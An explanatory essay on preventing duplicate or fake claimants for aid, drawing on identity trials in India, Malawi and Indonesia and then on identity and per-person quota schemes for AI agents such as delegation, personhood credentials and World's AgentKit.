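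The critics are right that authentication alone didn't reduce leakage in the randomised trial. The later fall in leakage may well be real, but it came from the state's decision to send less grain, and the evidence for it comes from comparisons over time. The fingerprint records made that decision possible, so one could attribute part of the fall to them, but one would then also have to attribute to them some of the grain that genuine households lost.

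Muralidharan and colleagues attribute much of the harm to how Jharkhand managed the change, which suggests that a more careful state could avoid it. The critics can reply that governments often manage such changes badly, and that people who live on rations can't wait for the problems to be fixed. The results in Andhra Pradesh show that a government can use fingerprints without much visible harm, at least if it keeps a way to pay people who have no card, but they don't show how many governments would do so. Neither state's results give much support to the idea that duplicates were the main problem.

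### Borrowers who could no longer change names

In Malawi, researchers tested whether fingerprinting could deter whitewashing. Many rural Malawians had no formal ID, and lenders accepted a letter from a village leader instead. A farmer who defaulted could try to borrow again under another name, especially after a change of loan officer. At the lender in the study, officers had typically been at their branch for only two years.

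In *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012) studied 3,206 farmers in 214 clubs who were applying for loans to grow paprika. All the farmers heard a talk about how defaulting could prevent them from getting future loans. In a randomly chosen half of the clubs, staff also took fingerprints and explained that lenders would be able to use them to look up each farmer's credit history. They rescanned one farmer's thumb to show the club that the computer could find that person's name.

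The 1,147 farmers who took loans borrowed an average of about $117 each. The researchers used farmers' answers from before the loans to estimate how likely each borrower was to repay. Two months after the due date, farmers in the riskiest fifth had repaid an average of 66.7% of their loans if they had no fingerprints on file, compared with 92.2% if they had been fingerprinted. Fingerprinting made no clear difference among the other four fifths, many of whom were already repaying almost everything.

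The gain for the riskiest group is large, but the method may exaggerate it. The researchers estimated risk from the repayments of the farmers without fingerprints, then used those estimates to sort the same farmers into groups. A farmer who defaulted through bad luck would make similar farmers look riskier, which could push some unlucky defaulters into the riskiest group. Personal details such as age and past borrowing explained only 5% of the variation in repayment, but adding the place and week in which staff visited a farmer's club raised this to 46%. The "riskiest" farmers were therefore largely those from places where repayment was poor.

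The experiment didn't catch anyone borrowing under two names. Giné and colleagues acknowledge having no systematic evidence that defaulters borrowed under false identities, though anecdotes had convinced the lender's managers that it happened. Loan officers didn't seem to know which clubs had given fingerprints, and they approved loans at about the same rate in both groups. Repayment seems to have improved because farmers believed that a default would hurt their chances of future loans. Some planned more cautiously, and fingerprinted farmers borrowed slightly less on average.

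In Friedman and Resnick's dues-paying model, people who can change names freely make everyone with a new name worse off. The Malawi result is encouraging for newcomers because fingerprinting made names harder to replace without making new names worth less. About three quarters of the borrowers had never had a loan before, and fingerprinting didn't make farmers less likely to get one. The drawback is that it also stops a farmer whose crop fails for lack of rain from starting again under a new name.

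### Applying in person in Indonesia

A helper can also try to deter ineligible people by making it inconvenient to apply. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, tested this in 400 Indonesian villages with a cash programme that paid very poor families about $130 a year for up to six years.

In half the villages, the government followed its usual procedure. Officials started from a list made in 2008, added households that they or village leaders thought were poor, and visited them to ask about 30 questions on things such as their roof and whether they owned a motorbike. In the other half, families had to travel to a registration site, wait in line and answer the questions there. Travel and waiting cost the average household about $1.70 in money and lost time. Officials then visited the homes of those who passed, unless the 2008 survey had already found the household very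 poor. About a third of the applicants who got a home visit failed it.

Poorer households were more likely to apply. Among households ranked by spending, 61% of those near the bottom applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% near the top. The households that received the money spent 21% less per person than those chosen by the usual procedure, and the very poorest were twice as likely to receive it.

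The burden of applying didn't increase exclusion overall, even though about 40% of the poorest households never applied. The usual procedure excluded more of them because officials interviewed only about a third of households, and a family that wasn't on the list had no way to apply. A genuine newcomer family that had arrived since 2008 could be missing from the old list but could still apply at a registration site.

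The researchers randomly placed some registration sites further away, which reduced the number of applicants without making them any poorer on average. They point out that a longer trip can be harder for poor people, who walk, than for rich people, who take a bus.

### Whether the burden would stop a principal with many names

Alatas and colleagues conclude that better-off households stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the test. A household in the middle of the income scale had only a 3.6% chance of passing. But that chance of receiving $130 a year for six years was still worth about $28 on average, or 16 times the cost of applying. Many people who stayed away must have cared little about money that might come years later, or disliked the trip for reasons beyond its cost.

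A principal with many names would be less likely to give up for those reasons. If each false household had a 10% chance of getting through, it would bring in an average of $13 in the first year alone, for $1.70 worth of effort. The principal could also pay others to stand in line. A burden heavy enough to make this unprofitable would also drive away most genuine applicants, as with the entry fee that consumes nearly all of an equal share.

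The Indonesian screen also works best when applicants know that the poor are more likely to pass but don't know exactly how officials decide. Alatas and colleagues explain that if everyone understood the formula, the better-off people who applied would be those it wrongly classifies as poor. A principal who designs false households to pass the test is an extreme case of an applicant who understands the formula.

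The home visits would be a much greater obstacle. An official had visited the home of every household that received money, either during the trial or in 2008. Someone who wanted ten payments would need ten homes that looked poor and ten families who appeared to live in them. The researchers did not look for people applying under several names and report no duplicates, so the trial can't show how well the visits would stop such applicants.

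A burdensome application is nearly useless as a defence if the whole process happens online, because fraudsters can automate it. They already use AI to fill in American student-aid applications, so a longer form would mainly burden genuine applicants. Automation helps fraudsters much less when an official visits the applicant's home, so a helper who wants to make applying easier would do better to shorten the form and keep the visit.

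## Identity checks for AI agents

Unlike a family, which can live in only one home at a time, an AI agent can run as many copies at once. Its operator can start another copy in seconds and delete it just as quickly. A helper who receives requests from agents therefore has to decide what to count as a separate requester.

### What counts as one agent

"One agent" could mean the underlying model, a running copy of it, the account or cryptographic key it uses, or the person or organisation it works for. Millions of people can use the same model, so counting each model as one applicant would merge most of those people into a handful of applicants.

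A count of running copies would do the opposite. An individual's draft on the website of the IETF, an internet standards body, describes agents that start child agents to complete subtasks. Suppose Leila asks an agent to find her emergency housing, and it starts five child agents to contact five shelters. She now has six agents, but only because a programmer divided the work that way, so the number doesn't measure how badly she needs a bed.

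Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its current task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations. If identities last for only one task, an honest user could go through hundreds of them, and each would look like a stranger to the helper.

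Help is usually meant for a person or an organisation, so it makes more sense to count these principals than agents, and to let each principal run as many agents as it likes. Counting principals is difficult because the helper sees only the agents.

### Agents and owners on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral in early 2026, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that it listed only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz's Gal Nagli, quoted in Fortune (2026), called the site largely "humans operating fleets of bots". Moltbook didn't limit how fast people could register agents, so anyone could have added millions with a simple loop. It also didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

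If a helper had divided $1.5 million equally among the registered agents, the average owner would have received $88. A newcomer who registered another 1.5 million agents would have received half the money.

The figures show that registering agents on Moltbook was easy. They don't show that anyone did so to extract help, since nobody was handing out aid there, or how the agents were distributed among the owners. The 17,000 owners are also accounts, and some people may have had several. World, an identity network co-founded by Sam Altman, claims that a small number of people used many agents to promote cryptocurrency tokens and distort engagement figures, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. World offers a product to prevent this, so it has an interest in the problem.

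### Four kinds of check

**A signing key** shows that an agent is the same one as before. The agent's software creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the helper the public one. At the next contact, the helper sends a random number, the agent signs it with the private key, and the helper checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the agent holds the same private key as the one that made contact earlier. But two keys don't prove two parties, because one party can create thousands of keys in minutes on an ordinary laptop.

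Many agents use a weaker check, an API key, which works like a password sent with every request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that API keys don't prove identity, because anyone who obtains one can use it. Moltbook's database exposed the API keys of all its agents, so an intruder could have posted as any of them, including those with the best reputations.

**Authenticated delegation** shows that an agent acts for a particular principal. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed a framework for this, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes as authenticated, authorised and auditable. In Leila's case, it could work like this:

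1. Leila logs in to an identity provider that the helper trusts.
2. She approves a statement that the agent with a certain key may request housing help for her until Friday, and the provider signs it.
3. The agent sends this statement with its request, and signs the request with its own key.
4. The helper checks both signatures, the expiry date and whether the statement covers this kind of request.

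The agent can give each child agent a narrower statement, so the helper can trace all six agents back to Leila. But if the provider gives an account to any email address, she can open ten accounts and send an agent from each.

A personhood credential shows that the person behind a request is real and holds no other credential from the same issuer. Adler and colleagues, who proposed these credentials in 2024, also wanted each holder to have a different pseudonym at every service, so that services could not link their records. The blind signatures in Friedman and Resnick's scheme serve a similar purpose.

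One way to build such a credential starts with a secret number, s, that only Leila's phone holds. The issuer checks that she is human and hasn't enrolled before, then adds a value derived from s to a list. When she goes to a food bank, her phone computes the pseudonym

p = H(s, "food bank"),

where H is a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same output but is practically impossible to reverse. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the food bank that p comes from a secret on the issuer's list without revealing which one. If Leila returns, her phone produces the same p, so the food bank can see that she has already had a parcel. A clinic would see H(s, "clinic") and couldn't match the two.

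A deposit shows that somebody had money to lock up. If each identity needs a $100 deposit, an attacker with $10,000 can run 100 at once and reuse any money that comes back. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer argues that payments add a cost but can't enforce uniqueness. For example, agents with enough money could buy every ticket to an event. The engineer is promoting World's alternative, but Friedman and Resnick's example of rich and poor players supports the same conclusion.

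| Check | What it proves | What one party needs for ten identities |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | The same key holder has returned | Ten free keys |
| Delegation | The agent acts for a particular account | Ten accounts with the provider |
| Personhood credential | A human has enrolled once with this issuer | Nine other people's credentials |
| Deposit | Somebody had the money | Ten deposits, possibly refundable |

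Keys and delegation therefore limit an attacker only when they lead back to a principal that is hard to multiply.

### One request through AgentKit

World's AgentKit, launched in March 2026, combines delegation with a personhood credential called a World ID. A person gets a World ID through an iris scan by a device called the Orb and can then link agents to it. This lets services set limits per person.

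Exa, a search service that AI agents can use, gives each verified human 100 free requests a month. Before her agent can use this allowance, Leila has to register the agent's wallet, which contains a signing key and can also hold money. She registers it in AgentBook, a public register that links it to an anonymous ID for her. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains what happens next:

1. The agent sends a search request without paying.
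2. Exa replies that payment is required and includes a challenge for the agent to sign.
3. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet and sends the request again.
4. Exa checks the signature to confirm that the agent controls the wallet.
5. Exa looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds Leila's anonymous ID.
6. Exa checks how many free requests that ID has used this month. If there are any left, the agent gets its results. Otherwise it has to pay.

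Exa counts searches and page retrievals separately, but all of a person's agents share each count. Suppose one of Leila's agents has made 60 free searches this month and another has made 40. Together they have reached the limit of 100, so neither can make another free search until next month, and registering 50 more agents wouldn't help. If the limit applied to each agent instead, her 52 agents could make 5,200 free searches a month.

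Fernandez recommends a quota per principal, which requires a correct list of who controls each agent. AgentBook is an attempt to build that list. The list will be accurate only if the iris scans stop people from enrolling twice and nobody registers an agent on someone else's behalf.

Exa doesn't check whether anyone needs free searches. A charity could use the same steps to limit each person to one application for rent money, but it would still have to find out who was behind on rent.

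World has also tried the limit on physical goods. In June 2026, it offered 500 hats to verified people only, with a limit of one each. Agents had to find the online shop, apply a discount and complete the order. Unchained reports that buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed all 500, and that creating extra agents didn't make anyone eligible for more. This shows that a limit per person can work in a real shop, but it's weak evidence about determined attackers, because few people would recruit strangers just to get extra hats.

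### Standards, registries and adoption

NIST began with agents that a business runs on its own systems. Booth and colleagues left for later external agents from untrusted sources, which are the kind a helper usually deals with. By August, NIST was warning that consumer services face a greater challenge, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from a human. Work on credentials that tie agents to their users was still at an early stage.

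The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and in October NIST published ten principles for business and consumer uses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only the access it needs. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology can't yet fully meet all ten. A practice guide is due later. In November, the status on NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* was still "Soliciting Comments". (US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Forkast (2026) reports that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-year.

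These principles wouldn't prevent Sybil attacks on their own. A company could launch a thousand agents, all traceable to it, and ask for help through each one. The helper would still need to limit how much help each company could get, and would need some way to find out whether one person owned several companies.

Agent registries have a similar gap. Base, a blockchain network with its own registry, says registering an agent lets other agents find it, lets services confirm that a request comes from it, and lets it build a reputation. None of this shows whether two entries have the same owner. An owner can also whitewash a bad reputation by registering a new entry. AgentBook goes further by linking each wallet to a verified human.

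A few businesses have adopted AgentKit or similar checks. Exa uses it for free searches, and Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, uses it to decide which kind of browser session an agent gets. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that in October World began offering banks a set of tools that includes checks on AI agents.

The largest adoption figure comes from DefiLlama's interviewer, who says that x402, the payment standard on which AgentKit builds, processed 100 million payments in its first six months. This figure does not show how many people or agents made those payments, and an agent can pay through x402 without any proof that a human is behind it. The hat sale had only 500 buyers, but each had to pass the identity check.

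### Rented and stolen credentials

On Idena, organisers controlled many accounts even though each belonged to a different human. AI agents make this easier, because a person who has delegated to an agent once may not need to do anything else. If an organiser paid 100 people to each register one of the organiser's agents in their own name, all 100 agents would pass every step of Exa's check.

The helper could ask people to renew their delegation every month with a face scan. The organiser would then have to coordinate 100 people every month, but could pay them more. The scans would also be a nuisance to honest users, some of whom would fail them.

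Account recovery protects better against people who sell a credential outright. World's engineer says the new version of World ID lets people recover their accounts and replace their keys. If sellers can take back what they sold, buyers have less reason to pay. Recovery does little about renting, because the owner has no reason to take back a credential that brings in money every month.

A helper can also make credentials less valuable to an organiser by changing the form of the help. If a charity pays rent directly to the landlord, an organiser can't keep the money unless the tenant later hands over an equivalent sum or the landlord is part of the scheme.

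Credential theft harms the owner as well as the helper. A thief who obtained the key to Leila's wallet could use up her free searches, and Exa would then refuse her agents. If the help were food, she could go hungry because the records showed she had already eaten. NIST recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and tokens that work only for an agent that holds the matching key. These measures make theft harder, but they don't stop people from lending their credentials.

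### Accepting several issuers

A personhood credential guarantees one identity per human only within a single issuer. World plans to accept other evidence besides Orb scans, such as passports with readable chips. This would help people who live far from an Orb. But someone with an iris scan and two passports might get three credentials unless the issuers could recognise that they were the same person. World says it will merge the kinds of evidence into one system. Issuers could instead compare their records to catch duplicates, but they would also learn where else each person had enrolled.

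A helper may do better to tolerate some duplicates. Suppose 1,000 people apply for equal shares of $12,000, and 150 of them can't get a credential from the only accepted issuer. The other 850 get about $14 each, and the 150 get nothing. Now suppose the helper accepts a second issuer, which makes credentials available to everyone, but 200 people enrol with both. Each of the 1,200 names gets $10, so everyone gets something, but the duplicates take $2,000, a sixth of the budget.

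With two issuers, nobody can claim more than two shares without using someone else's credential. Claiming two shares is a much smaller problem than one attacker using a million free keys to claim shares.

### What the checks reveal

A pseudonym for each service protects privacy only if nothing else links a person's visits. In Exa's system, a public register links each person's agents to one anonymous ID. Another service that looked up those agents would presumably find the same ID, and the two services could combine their records. They wouldn't learn Leila's name from the ID, but her searches might reveal it. With the separate pseudonyms that Adler and colleagues proposed, the services would have no common ID to match.

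Iris scans carry a longer-term risk because people can't replace their irises as they would a leaked password. World stores the data in encrypted pieces across a network of computers, but that protection could fail.

NIST's principles call for a tamper-evident record of what each agent does, traceable to whoever launched the agent. A bank may need this to resolve a disputed payment, but a food bank needs to know only whether a person has already had this week's parcel. A woman hiding from a violent partner might stay away if a record could show where she had asked for help.

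### Principals with good reason to run many agents

A limit per principal doesn't have to restrict the number of agents. Leila's five child agents can contact five shelters at once, as long as she ends up with only one bed.

Intermediaries are harder to accommodate. Suppose a caseworker at a legal aid office uses agents to apply for help for 200 clients. If the helper counts every application against the caseworker's credential, 199 clients could be refused. The office can avoid this by getting a delegation from each client, so that the helper counts each application against that client.

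A helper can't easily tell 200 clients who have delegated to a caseworker from 200 people who have rented their credentials to an organiser. It can reduce the risk of fraud by paying the clients directly. An honest caseworker loses nothing, while an organiser has to persuade 200 people to hand over money already in their bank accounts.

### People and organisations who can't pass

To use AgentKit, a person needs the World App, a verified World ID and a supported agent. Unchained lists Claude Code and Codex among the supported agents, and both are mainly tools for programmers. Someone who has just lost their home is unlikely to have all of these. Accepting passports would help some people who can't reach an Orb, but not a refugee without papers or someone whose phone can't read a passport's chip.

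A new organisation can have a similar problem. A group of neighbours who start delivering food the day after a flood may have no registration, bank account or past work to show. They could use their own personhood credentials, but a helper who funds groups might then count ten neighbours as ten applicants. If the helper accepted any group that registered, one person could register several fake ones.

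Some agents have no identifiable operator. A user's relative may have set one up without arranging any delegation, or the user may not know which company runs the service. These agents' requests could still describe real emergencies.

Programmers use services called faucets to get free test currency. The builders of Chainlink's *Human Faucet*, a hackathon project, say that bots drain some faucets, while others require users to hold real cryptocurrency first. They propose one payment per World ID instead, which would replace the cryptocurrency requirement with a requirement to have a verified World ID.

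### Help for those who can't be verified

A helper can offer more limited help to agents that fail an identity check. Browserbase gives a standard browser session to paying agents that lack valid proof of a human behind them, and an upgraded session to agents that have it. Exa lets unregistered agents pay for searches. Neither option helps somebody with no money, but a charity could offer free help in the same way. It could give information about shelters to every agent that asks and reserve cash for verified people. An attacker would gain little from requesting the same information a thousand times.

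Small cash payments are riskier. Suppose a charity sets aside $1,000 of its $10,000 budget for unverified applicants, and 100 genuine newcomers apply and get $10 each. If an attacker adds 9,900 agents, each applicant gets ten cents. The separate fund protects the other 90% of the budget, but the genuine newcomers get almost nothing.

Vouching can limit the number of false identities. If each verified person may vouch for three newcomers a year, and newcomers can't vouch until they are verified themselves, ten dishonest members can bring in only 30 false identities a year. If newcomers could vouch immediately, those 30 could bring in 90 more, who could bring in another 270. The rule is hard on people who have no one to vouch for them, so a charity using this rule would need to give a larger allowance to the shelters and clinics that meet them, and would have to trust their staff.

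Human review can help people who have neither documents nor contacts, but agents can send requests faster than staff can read them. At ten minutes each, 10,000 requests would take one reviewer about 208 eight-hour days. NIST warns that people who supervise their own agents start approving requests without thinking when there are too many of them, and a charity's staff could do the same, or start refusing everything.

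The best evidence for keeping a fallback comes from comparing two programmes for people rather than AI agents. Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no Smartcard, while Jharkhand required a fingerprint match.

A helper that can't tell who operates an agent could reply with a time and place for the person behind the request to meet a member of staff. That person could then get help without a credential, but an attacker with 100 agents would have to turn up 100 times or send other people. Staff would still have to recognise anyone who came back under another name, and visit people too ill to travel.
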